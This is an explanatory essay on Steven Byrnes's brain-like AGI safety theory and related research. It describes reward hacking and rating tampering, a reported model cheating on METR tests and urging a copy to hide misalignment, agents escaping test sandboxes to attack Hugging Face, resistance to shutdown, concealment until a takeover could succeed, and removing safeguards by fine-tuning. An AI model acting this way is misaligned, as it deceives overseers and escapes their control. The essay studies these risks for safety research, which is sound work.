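Active inference differs more clearly in how it treats information. It scores a plan partly by how much the plan will reduce uncertainty, so curiosity is built in. An ordinary reward-seeking planner looks for information only if it helps to earn reward. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka gave monkeys a choice between a cue that showed whether a large or a small drink was coming and one that did not. The monkeys strongly preferred the informative cue, even though their choice did not affect the drink, and their dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of information much as they do to the prospect of water. This fits active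 inference, but a designer could get the same behaviour from a reward-seeking planner by adding a reward for information. The two theories are therefore hard to tell apart by behaviour unless someone fixes the expectations or the rewards in advance.

Byrnes's further reason for keeping a reward function is that learning to predict the senses can tell an animal what will happen but doesn't make it prefer one outcome to another. He notes that if programmers set the reward in a model-based game player to zero everywhere, the player will never start to fight for justice. This is a good argument against the idea that motives appear automatically in a clever enough predictor. It is weaker against active inference, which also requires an innate preference for some outcomes and differs only in how it represents that preference.

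### What is standard and what is Byrnes's own

Most neuroscientists would accept that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits for hunger, escape and social behaviour, that the cortex learns a great deal, and that the amygdala can attach fear to new cues. Byrnes's contribution is to combine these findings into a single account with a fairly sharp boundary between the learning and steering subsystems. He also makes the much stronger claims that nearly the whole learning subsystem starts out useless and that every human desire traces back to the steering subsystem. He thinks neuroscientists in the "connectionist" tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, would mostly agree about the learning subsystem, but evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would not. He says most neuroscientists have never explicitly asked the question.

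Byrnes is also more confident in some parts of the theory than others. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he calls the two-subsystem background, the innate detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid in my mind", but describes his circuits for particular social instincts as much more speculative. One proposed circuit starts with a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that switches on whenever a person thinks of another human being. In this proposed circuit, the brain then briefly ignores the state of its own body, so that the innate circuits can treat whatever feeling the cortex is simulating as the other person's. If the person likes the other, the other's pleasure becomes rewarding. Byrnes guesses that the signal comes from a small group of cells in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, but nobody has found it. An earlier chapter, *Symbol grounding & human social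 instincts*, offers its examples only as the kinds of algorithm that researchers should look for.

Researchers could test the simpler part of the theory in mice by silencing an innate detector from birth and repeatedly pairing a harmless sound with the sight that normally triggers the detector. If Byrnes is right, the mice should not learn to react to the sound unless some other innate circuit responds to the same sight. The researchers would also need to find the predictor, a group of cells in the striatum or amygdala that learns from that detector's signals. Compassion would be much harder to test because nobody yet knows which detector to silence.

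## What could go wrong with a machine that learns as a brain does?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical machine that learns and thinks by the brain's main principles. If Byrnes is right about the brain, the people who build one will have to supply a reward function, as the hypothalamus and brainstem do for an animal. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he writes that the source code will have a slot for this function, in which the programmers can put whatever they want. He thinks nobody yet knows what to put there so that the machine cares whether people live or die. Nobody has built such a machine, so all the evidence comes from animals and from machines that work differently.

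### What the argument assumes

In *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), a chapter of his online series, Byrnes defines technical alignment as building an AGI that has the motives its designers intended. He expects this to fail for several reasons, and the neuroscience supports only some of them.

The premise with the most direct support is that the machine would have a reward function, since brains have innate rewards. (A machine built on active inference would have expectations instead, but someone would have to choose those too.) But neuroscience does not determine what programmers would put in the reward function, so Byrnes also needs a claim about what they know how to write. Nearly all reward functions in use today score only what a machine does or what happens in the world, such as winning at chess. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist" and believes they always lead to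 badly misaligned AGI. One of his reasons is that a penalty for lying is hard to distinguish from a penalty for getting caught. If supervisors catch most lies, a machine that can tell which ones they will miss gets the most reward by telling only those. This shows that such a reward does not guarantee honesty, but it does not rule out an honest machine.

The argument also assumes that the machine would plan with a world model. The experiments with devalued food show that rats use some knowledge of consequences, and people clearly plan much further ahead. Byrnes's argument requires a machine that can carry out its own plans over months or years in unfamiliar circumstances. He includes this ability in what he means by AGI, so the premise holds by definition.

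Like a brain, the machine would also keep learning throughout its life. Developers could prevent this by freezing its weights after training, as they usually do with language models, but the machine would then be less capable. Byrnes expects that competitors would not accept this.

The last premise, that the machine would resist changes to its goals, comes from an argument about planning called *instrumental convergence*, which holds that many different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer will probably cure less of it if its programmers switch it off or change its goal, so a good plan for curing cancer includes preventing both. The same reasoning favours acquiring money and influence. Byrnes applies the argument only to machines with preferences about the future, especially weeks or more ahead. He notes that people have such preferences but also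 care about other things, such as being a good friend. People sometimes try to change what they want, as when a gambler enters treatment. He therefore thinks resistance is avoidable in principle, but he doubts that a machine with no long-term goals would achieve much.

When a program learns to behave badly, developers currently switch it off, change the reward and try again. OpenAI researchers described one such program in 2016, which learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It scored by circling through the same few targets, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Its average score was about 20% higher than human players'. Byrnes expects trial and error to keep working until machines plan well enough to treat the programmers as obstacles. A machine with the wrong goal might then hide the problem until nobody could switch it off. This prediction is hard to test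 in advance because he also expects trial and error to work well today.

### An example with ratings

Suppose a machine does office work, and its reward is the rating a supervisor gives each job. Good work gets 0.9, because the supervisor always finds something to criticise. The machine could get 1.0 by changing the rating in the supervisor's database.

The first example is a model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.5. After many jobs, it values doing the job at 0.9 and tampering with its ratings, which it has never tried, at 0. Then it changes a rating by accident, and the value of tampering rises to 0.5. That is still below 0.9, so it goes back to work. Three more accidents raise the value to 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.9375, after which it chooses tampering over working. Researchers call this reward hacking: earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The learning algorithm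 is working correctly, because tampering does earn more.

Now consider a planner that has never tampered but can foresee the result. Its world model correctly predicts that changing the database would produce a rating of 1.0. Whether this appeals to the planner depends on what it came to value in training. Every finished job came with a rating, so training could have attached value to the work, to the rating or to a mixture:

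| What the machine values | Value of doing the job | Value of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work | 0.9 | 0 |
| Work and rating about equally | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The rating | 0.9 | 1.0 |

All three machines behave the same way until they think of the database. Then the one that values only the rating tampers, and the others refuse. A machine that cares about its work also has a reason to avoid tampering even once, because the experience could change what it values. Byrnes makes the same point in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) about people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted.

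The difference between the machine's values and its reward is good in this case, but such a difference can also do harm. Suppose longer reports always got better ratings in training, and the machine came to value length. It would then write forty pages when asked for a one-paragraph summary. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a machine learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 by training a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end.

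Further correction by reward helps with the long reports. If the supervisor rates the forty pages at 0.2, the error is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, and the machine values length less. But a false rating also counts as reward, so once the machine has started tampering, further learning only strengthens the habit. Byrnes describes this as a catch-22. If the machine's values come to predict reward perfectly, it will want to take control of its own reward, and if they don't, its goals differ from those its reward function specifies. He proposes judging each change by whether it brings the machine closer to what the designer wanted, rather than by how accurately the machine predicts reward, but nobody has a reliable way to do that automatically.

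Correction can also come too late. A brain-like machine would get a reward or penalty after each action, so it would soon unlearn most mistaken goals. Byrnes therefore thinks that goal misgeneralisation matters only when a machine avoids the experience that would correct it or does something irreversible, such as rewriting its reward function or building another AGI. Many researchers worry about goal misgeneralisation more broadly, but these cases include the actions they fear most.

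### Electrodes, drugs and contraception

The classic biological evidence for reward hacking comes from James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University. In 1954 they reported that rats would press a lever to send a small current through electrodes in certain parts of their brains, some of them hundreds of times an hour. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague gave rats one hour a day with two levers, one for stimulation and one for food. Some spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved.

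These rats resemble the learner that has already tampered with its reward signal. The experimenters implanted the electrodes and put the lever within reach, so the experiments don't show that an animal would plan to stimulate its own brain. The result also depends on the conditions. Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer reported in 1964 that rats that could stimulate themselves around the clock for weeks still ate and slept.

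Addictive drugs may affect the error signal directly, which would be worse than a false rating. A rating of 1.0 stops producing errors once the learner expects it. David Redish proposed in 2004 that a drug adds a burst of dopamine, D, that no expectation can cancel:

$$\delta = \max\big(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) + D,\; D\big)$$

In this model, a drug keeps the prediction error from falling below a fixed amount, D, so the learned value of taking the drug keeps growing. If D is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5, the value rises by at least 0.1 with every dose. Because some error always remains, the model also predicts that an animal will learn about a new cue even when a familiar one already predicts the drug. With other rewards, the familiar cue normally prevents this learning, an effect called blocking. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found that blocking also occurs with cocaine in rats,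 so the simple version of the theory is probably wrong, at least for that drug.

Human addiction is closer to the worry about machines, because people often take the first dose voluntarily and then continue against their better judgement. But not every user becomes dependent. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated in 2011, from a large American survey, that about 21% of cocaine users and 68% of nicotine users do so at some point. Many people foresee the danger and never start, just as the machine that values its work leaves the database alone.

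Contraception is the usual example of how a mind's goals can differ from the goal of the process that made it. Genes for sexual desire spread because they led to offspring, yet people use contraception to have sex without having children. This is reward hacking if evolution is treated as the designer and sexual pleasure as the reward. If reproduction is instead the reward and human drives are what evolution learned, it is goal misgeneralisation, because drives that led to children among our ancestors no longer reliably do so. Byrnes doubts that AGI will be developed in the way this second comparison implies. Evolution could shape human behaviour only by shaping drives, which then shaped learning, whereas he expects programmers to write a machine's drives directly. Evolution also can't correct a problem within a generation. Contraception therefore shows that a mind's goals can diverge in this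 way, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen if designers were monitoring the machine and could intervene.

### Why safety tests could go out of date

People usually use the same language model that the developer tested, but a machine that kept learning would gradually change after testing. In the rating example, a machine that values its work would pass a test in which the testers left the database open. If it later changed a few ratings by accident while repairing the software, it could come to prefer tampering, and the test result would no longer apply.

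New knowledge can also change what a goal means. Byrnes imagines a machine whose goal is to do what a particular person wants. At first it treats the person as having one consistent set of wishes. As it learns more psychology, it finds that these wishes conflict and depend on the situation, so its goal no longer clearly favours one action. He warns that this could happen after seven years of scrupulously helpful behaviour.

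Making copies would increase the risk. Suppose 1,000 copies work for different companies and each learns separately. If each has a 0.1% chance of developing a dangerous goal in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does that month is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The developer could instead pool what the copies learn and keep them identical, but then any fault would spread to all of them.

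Regular retesting would help, but Byrnes points out that if a machine has spent six months building a company, each of its decisions depends on what it has learned about that business. An inspector who looks at one decision in a thousand would lack this knowledge, and acquiring it could take almost as much work as following the whole project. He is right that this makes subtle faults hard to find. But auditors of human companies face the same problem, and some wrongdoing, such as an unexplained payment to a director, looks suspicious even to someone who knows little about the business.

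Byrnes also infers from continual learning that a machine's early training would matter little in the long run. The machine would adapt to the real world, which its programmers can't control, just as grown-up children adapt to life away from their parents. This is in some tension with his point about drugs. A machine that refuses to tamper keeps the values it learned early, so its early training could have a permanent effect.

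### How much warning would there be?

A machine with bad goals might give little warning, because it would have a reason to behave well until it was confident of success. Byrnes compares this to a coup, which people tend not to launch until they are fairly sure it will work.

A sudden gain in efficiency could also leave people little time to react. Better language models have mostly needed more chips and money, so outsiders can roughly follow their progress. A much more efficient algorithm could improve AI without a visible increase in either. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would probably be enough to match the human brain, though he thought the true figure could plausibly be 100 times lower or higher. A leading AI chip from 2022 can do about that many. If Carlsmith's estimate is right and somebody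 discovers the brain's learning algorithm, a data centre that already had 100,000 of these chips could run roughly 100,000 human-level minds. At the high end of his range, it could run about 1,000.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that it might take 30 person-years of research or less to get from the first impressive results of an algorithm that learns as a brain does to superintelligence. No precedent supports a figure that low. New methods in AI have usually needed years of refinement, and about six years passed between the first transformer and GPT-4. Chips also need enough memory and fast enough connections, as well as speed of calculation. But the history of methods that depended on scale is a poor guide to one that didn't, so a sudden jump is possible even if it isn't the most likely outcome.

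### Cheating by current models

Some current AI systems already do something similar to tampering with ratings. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

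The cheating made Sol's abilities very hard to measure. METR normally counts cheating as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. But METR's estimate of the length of task Sol could complete half the time changed enormously when it counted the cheating differently.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
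| Left out | 71 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. When it left out the cheating, its 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. It also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The behaviour also appeared outside METR's tests. R&D World quotes documentation in which OpenAI acknowledges that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

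Sol had probably learned in training that passing a test was what counted, and kept that habit when it was tested. It was probably not learning to cheat during the test, since a model's weights normally stay fixed while testers use it. If the habit did come from training, the cheating began as reward hacking and carried over to tests that gave no reward. The cheating does not show whether Sol valued scores for their own sake.

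METR found the results partly reassuring. Sol had misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed similar incidents and shared them, which suggests that it would notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

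METR also found that Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, which makes it more plausible that later models could learn to evade detection. This doesn't show which of the machines in the rating example Sol resembles. An interest in how a test works is similar to an interest in the supervisor's database, but knowing what the test checks could also help a model whose only goal was to do the task well.

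Sol's cheating supports Byrnes only in part, because Sol is a language model and not a brain-like AGI. The cheating shows that a capable system may exploit its tests even when it can understand what the testers want, but not that a brain-like machine would do so more often or would seek power.

### Values from text and values from reward

According to Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes puts the chance of disaster from AI at 90%. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes complains that researchers who focus on language models often put the chance at 50% or less, and he traces much of the disagreement to where those models get their abilities.

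A language model is first trained to continue text that people wrote, and this pretraining gives it many human habits and values. Byrnes illustrates the importance of pretraining with made-up numbers for finding a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights might succeed with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human preferences to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Pretraining would then account for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability increases. On this view, most current models are decent because people often are, and reinforcement learning mainly selects among behaviours the model already has. Byrnes expects the human influence to weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fits this expectation but doesn't establish the cause.

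Byrnes argues that a brain-like machine would not get its values by imitating text. If it saw a man queuing for ice cream, it would learn that the man wants ice cream and that queuing is how to get it, but it would join the queue only if it already wanted ice cream. He thinks people often copy each other because innate social drives make them want to, and a machine would have no such drives unless somebody programmed them in.

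That is a good reason not to expect kindness to appear automatically, but a developer could give a machine human habits first and add brain-like learning afterwards. DeepMind did something like this with AlphaGo, which learned from human games of Go before it improved by playing against itself. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Developers may likewise stop using human examples if they get better results without them.

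Learning from human text may not be enough to make a machine safe. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that AGI trained like today's best models could learn to deceive people for higher reward and acquire goals that carry over to situations it was not trained on. The danger Byrnes describes is therefore not limited to brain-like machines, although they might have fewer human habits to counteract it.

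Another reply comes from *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), in which the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward changes what a learner values but need not become its goal. The machine that values finished work is an example, and Byrnes also accepts this possibility. The reply weakens the claim that every clever learner will eventually seize control of its own reward. But it leaves open what the machine will value instead, and it doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence. A machine that cares only about finishing its work, and would never touch its ratings, could still try to stop someone from switching it off before the job is done.

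## Could motives modelled on ours make an artificial mind safe?

Steven Byrnes sees two ways to give a brain-like machine good motives. In what he calls *controlled AGI*, designers choose a goal, such as doing what a supervisor wants, and try to make the machine want that and little else. In *social-instinct AGI*, they work out which innate drives produce human compassion and concern for approval, and program something similar into the machine. Neither approach is ready, because researchers cannot reliably make a machine want a chosen thing and have not written down the human drives in a form that a computer could run. Byrnes recommends research on both.

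The approaches differ most in new situations. If someone created simulated people, a machine with human-like drives could judge whether they deserve kindness roughly as a person would, by comparing them with familiar beings and noticing which thoughts make it care. A machine with a chosen goal could rely only on that goal, and its designers may never have considered simulated people. But if designers succeed in choosing a goal, they know what the machine is trying to do, whereas a machine with human-like drives might decide for itself what to pursue, as children do.

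### Detecting another person's feelings

To build compassion into a machine, designers would need to know how innate circuits can tell that somebody else is happy or in pain. Byrnes hypothesises that if Ana sees her friend Ben cut his finger, a signal switches on in her hypothalamus or brainstem. The signal comes from a predictor that innate detectors for faces, voices and touch have trained since infancy to respond whenever she thinks about a person. Her cortex then imagines how Ben feels, using some of the same patterns that are active when she is hurt, and her own pain predictor responds to them. Because the person signal is on, her innate circuits treat this pain as Ben's. She likes Ben, so the result is a negative reward, and helping him becomes appealing.

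Ordinary learning would soon undo this arrangement. The predictor is trained to match Ana's own state, and her finger is fine, so each response to a friend's injury would be corrected as a false alarm. With a learning rate of 0.5, a response of 0.8 would fall to 0.4 the next time and 0.2 the time after. To prevent this, Byrnes's circuit briefly ignores the state of Ana's own body while she imagines Ben's feelings.

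In a simplified version, the reward r depends on the other person's imagined feeling f and on how much Ana likes that person, k, which runs from −1 to 1:

$$r = k f$$

If Ben's pain is −1 and Ana's liking for him is 0.8, her reward is −0.8. If a rival she likes at −0.5 cuts his finger and feels the same pain, her reward is +0.5. Byrnes uses a single circuit to explain both compassion and spite. He also uses it to explain the wish for approval, since a friend who is pleased with Ana feels good, and that rewards her. He thinks the effect is especially strong when the friend's attention is on her.

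A reward like this depends on what the learner is thinking as well as what it does, so Byrnes hopes it would discourage even lies that the supervisor won't notice. Suppose such a lie earns a rating of 1.0 and honest work earns 0.9. A machine with a drive for approval would also imagine how the supervisor would feel about the lie. If that thought reduces its reward by 0.5, lying earns only 0.5 in total, which is less than honest work earns.

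### What the evidence supports

Animals do have innate circuits for caring behaviour. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues activated a group of cells in the medial preoptic area, the part of the hypothalamus where Byrnes expects to find his "person" signal. Male mice that had never mated, which usually attack pups, groomed them instead. In 2021 Ye Emily Wu, Weizhe Hong and colleagues studied mice that comfort stressed companions by grooming them, and traced the behaviour to cells in the amygdala that connect to the same area. But a mouse can probably smell a pup or a stressed companion, so neither experiment shows a circuit that responds to an imagined feeling, which is the unusual part of the hypothesis.

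Some evidence suggests that our response to another person's pain depends on whether we like them. In a 2006 study, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned volunteers as they watched people they had just met in a money game receive painful shocks. When the person in pain had played unfairly, men showed less activity in pain-related areas and more in reward-related areas. A circuit for both compassion and spite would produce this result, but so would many other arrangements.

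A better test would train an animal with a sound that always comes just before a companion arrives. If Byrnes is right, some cells in or near the hypothalamus should respond to the companion and, after training, to the sound alone. Silencing those cells should weaken the animal's reactions to the companion's pain but not to its own. Before an engineer could write a program based on this theory, researchers would also have to discover how the brain decides who is a friend and how strong the reward is compared with hunger or fear.

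Even a complete account might be hard to transfer to a machine, because the circuit relies on Ana and Ben being hurt by the same things. A machine that had never been hurt would have no pain predictor to reuse. Its designers would have to give it something like pain or train a predictor on people's reports of their own pain. Nautilus' *Can AI "Feel" Pain?* describes a preprint that found pain-like patterns of activity, distinct from fear and sadness, in 25 language models. The patterns responded to harm directed at the AI but not to harm to the user. One model, Qwen 2.5, chose to press a pain-relief button even when this harmed the user. The researchers do not claim that the models feel anything, and the work has not yet passed peer review. It still suggests that a machine could have the part of Byrnes's circuit that responds to harm to itself without the part that responds to harm to others.

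Geoffrey Hinton has proposed copying a more specific drive, the maternal instinct. According to *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI* (2026), a company's press release, he argued in August 2025 that a child controlling its mother is the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that he did not know how to build this instinct into AI. Wu and Dulac's work in mice shows that parental care has its own circuits, which makes it a sensible drive to study. But parents care mostly for their own children, and they often overrule their children's wishes.

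### Would human drives be good enough?

People have felt compassion throughout history, but they have also kept slaves and carried out massacres. The formula for Ana's reward suggests one reason. If she helps Ben, his pain ends, but the effort might reduce her reward by 0.3, for a total of −0.3. If she stops thinking about him instead, the signal switches off and her total is 0. A learner that only followed reward would therefore learn to look away. Byrnes connects this incentive with dehumanisation, in which people stop thinking of victims as people. Ana is less likely to look away if she has come to value Ben's welfare for itself, because looking away would then seem like a betrayal.

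Experience also affects who gets help. In 2014 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues showed that rats would free a trapped stranger from a familiar strain but not from an unfamiliar one. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. A machine whose early experience was limited to one company's staff might likewise learn to care about too few people.

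Byrnes replies that designers need not copy every human drive. They could leave out envy, and they could remove spite by preventing k from going below zero. This is an advantage over raising a child, but it weakens the best argument for copying humans, which is that the design has already been tested in billions of people, because nobody has met a mind with human compassion and no capacity for spite. Some drives may also be hard to separate, since the same wish for approval makes one person keep promises and another chase fame. And most people never hold much power, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about how a machine that could run thousands of copies of itself would behave.

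Some people have little compassion to begin with. In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated from earlier studies that about 1.2% of adults meet the criteria for psychopathy on the standard clinical checklist. Such people can often understand others' feelings. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands touching affectionately or painfully. Their brains responded less than other men's, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt. They seemed able to imagine the feelings but did not do it automatically. This fits Byrnes's view that compassion needs its own machinery and does not follow from intelligence. Designers who set one drive too low might likewise get a capable mind that behaves well only when it chooses to.

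Other researchers object that morality owes more to culture than to instinct. In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported the results of a game played in fifteen small-scale societies. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses the offer, neither gets anything. Societies' average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the money. The players presumably had much the same innate drives, so those drives cannot explain the difference. On this view, a machine could learn decency from human culture, as language models partly have, without a copy of the hypothalamus.

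Byrnes would answer that a machine without social drives could learn every rule of fairness and use them only to predict what people will do. Twin studies offer him some support. Essi Viding and colleagues estimated in 2005 that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between extremely callous seven-year-olds and other children. Both sides could easily be right about humans, because instinct could make people care what others think while culture supplies much of what others think. If so, a machine would need a good upbringing as well as humanlike social drives.

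### Attaching value to a concept

For controlled AGI, Byrnes has a more concrete proposal, which he calls a plan for "mediocre" alignment. Developers would first train a model to predict a large amount of data, such as videos, so that it learned concepts before it had any goals. They would then find the pattern of activity that represents "human flourishing", give that pattern a high value, and let the machine start making plans. Here is how such a machine might judge three of them, with made-up numbers:

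| Plan | How strongly it activates the pattern | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Build clinics for a poor region | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Alter its own concepts so that "flourishing" means hydrogen | 0 | 0 |
| Produce endless videos of happy people | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The hydrogen plan scores nothing because the machine judges it by its present concepts, and nobody flourishes as a result of the plan. Byrnes thinks judging plans this way would discourage the machine from fooling itself, just as someone who loves the Moon would not want to be tricked into guarding a paper cut-out. The videos are a worse problem because the developers may have found a pattern that responds to pictures of flourishing, or to people talking about it, as well as to flourishing itself.

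Anthropic did something loosely similar to Byrnes's plan with a language model in 2024. Its researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and made it much stronger. The model then brought up the bridge in almost every answer and sometimes claimed to be the bridge. So developers can find a concept in a trained network and change the model's behaviour by altering it. But the model became preoccupied with the bridge, which is different from wanting good things to happen to it. Byrnes's plan needs a machine with separate values that guide its planning.

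Byrnes doubts the plan. The concept could change as the machine learned more, and no later reward would correct it. He has also described a version in which people label the moments in videos that show flourishing, and a predictor trained on those labels supplies the machine's reward. He calls that version lousy, though not hopeless, and fears that methods for inspecting a network will not be good enough to check whether the machine is judging new plans correctly. Even if the concept is exactly right, a machine that wants people to flourish far into the future has a reason to stop anyone from changing what it wants. Designers could choose a concept such as obedience instead, but then the results would depend on who gives the orders.

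### Can a few wants control a large mind?

Anthony Zador makes a broader case for borrowing from the brain in *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026). He argues that in biological brains a small set of wants durably controls a much larger cognitive system, and that AI safety researchers should learn from this. As an example of what goes wrong without such control, he cites a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of supposedly sealed environments during a cybersecurity test. Roughly 700 of them joined a several-day attack on another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but returned to work when another agent urged it to continue. A few agents left, and almost none tried to alert a human.

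Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did not care. By his definitions, a system knows that an action is harmful if something inside it represents that fact, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. The agent that objected may therefore have cared briefly, until another agent argued it out of its objection. Hunger is much harder to change by argument, because the cells in the hypothalamus that produce it respond to food and the body's energy, and words cannot suppress them for long.

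By contrast, developers make a language model helpful and harmless in a final round of training, and The Transmitter describes the result as a veneer that can easily come off. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues provided good evidence for this in 2023, when they overcame the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A separate set of wants might resist persuasion better, but anyone who could edit the machine could edit the wants too.

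Hunger's control over people is also incomplete. In 1981 ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death for a political cause. Millions of people now take drugs such as semaglutide to make themselves less hungry, so the large cognitive system can turn down one of the wants that steer it. Zador could reply that these people are serving other wants, such as health, admiration or loyalty. That is plausible, but a designer would then have to predict how all of a machine's wants would combine once it was clever enough to alter them.

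Durable control also helps only if the wants are the right ones. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that squirrels hoard nuts because they want to, although the instinct spread because it helped them survive and breed. A machine could be just as firmly attached to a rough substitute for what its designers meant. A commenter on *Alignment as neural integration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that the separate desire system in Byrnes's scheme would probably just move the alignment problem into that system. This seems right, but moving the problem could still help. A few hundred lines of reward code are easier to inspect than billions of weights, although the code would not show what the machine had learned to value.

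Some researchers want to give machines hunger for a different reason. *AGI Needs Hunger*, a position paper, argues that current AI has no internal pressure to persist or care, and that general intelligence will require something like an animal's need for energy. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against the claim about persistence, since hundreds of agents kept at the attack for days without any such need. An energy need also looks like a poor choice for safety, because it gives a machine a direct reason to resist being unplugged.

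### Needs that can be satisfied

Hunger also stops once it is satisfied, a property that a designer might want to copy. A machine built to maximise something can always use more money and power to get more of it, whereas a machine with a set point has no reason to seek more once it reaches that point. One way to formalise this is to reward the reduction of a need, as some models of hunger do.

Telling a machine to keep a quantity near a set point may not be enough to make it do so. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models simple long-running tasks, such as keeping a quantity near a target or balancing several needs. The models often did well at first, then began to push one quantity ever higher, ignoring the target and the other needs. They succeeded to the end in some runs, so they apparently understood the task. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The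 set points were also given only as instructions, so the experiment does not show how a machine would behave if its training reward had a set point.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies the idea to wants a model has acquired by accident. It argues that hunger is compatible with being a good person, and that people rarely steal food when they can get it honestly. An AI that wants high scores would be similarly easy to satisfy. As long as developers did not catch it undermining their control, they could give it a perfect score for each task, and even apply the training update it wants to a copy of it that they never use. They might also add a small bonus for good work.

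To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, such as a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. They would adjust the payment until the AI had no preference. If its favourite outcome is worth 1 and the neutral one 0, the payment is then worth 0.99. An AI that is 90% sure the developers will keep their promise expects 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, from cooperating. It would gain from trying to take over only if it thought its chance of success was above 89%. For an AI that expected only 0.3 from honest work, that threshold would fall to 30%.

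The calculation fails if the AI has other, more ambitious goals. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and harmful. Once the easy motives are satisfied, the ambitious ones are nearly all that remains to influence its choices. Open rebellion would still be unattractive because the AI would risk losing what it has been given, but undetectable sabotage would carry no such risk. Satisfying the AI might also make it lazy, and training it to work hard again might make it want more than before, much as people get used to a higher salary. An AI far more powerful than humanity would probably not remain content under human control, so the proposal is meant for earlier systems, whose help with safety research is hard to check.

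The hardest step may be finding out what an AI wants. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 4.6 could choose between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It generally denied having preferences of its own. In one run it reluctantly picked the donation, though a mistake in the offer had made the gamble no better than the donation. In the other it declined both options, and two runs prove very little anyway. The proposal would be more useful for a model that cheats because it wants high scores. If the model cheats out of habit, guaranteeing it a score might change nothing.

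A machine whose needs can be satisfied may still have reason to acquire more resources, to make sure those needs are met. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it could always use more resources to check the count and guard against mistakes. Future supply is uncertain too. A machine with a 99% chance each year of getting what it needs has only about a 60% chance of getting it for fifty years in a row. If seizing the supply raised the yearly chance to 99.9%, the chance over fifty years would be about 95%, so a machine that planned that far ahead would have a strong reason to seize it.

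Designers could weaken that reason by giving the machine needs that begin and end with each task, so that next year's supply does not matter to it. But training might not produce such a short-sighted need, and a machine that keeps learning might lose it. Byrnes is sceptical of bodily needs for machines even in simple cases, such as a robot with a built-in urge to recharge its battery. He would rather the robot recharged only so that it could work for its supervisor, but that requires a way to make it care about the supervisor's wishes.

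## Can the data and methods of neuroscience make AI more reliable and easier to understand?

Neuroscience could also help with AI systems that have nothing like a brain's motives. Researchers can train an existing network on brain recordings, or examine it with methods neuroscientists developed for studying animal brains. The broadest survey of such ideas is *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap that assessed seven proposals. A revision in April 2025 added an eighth, the evolutionary curriculum.

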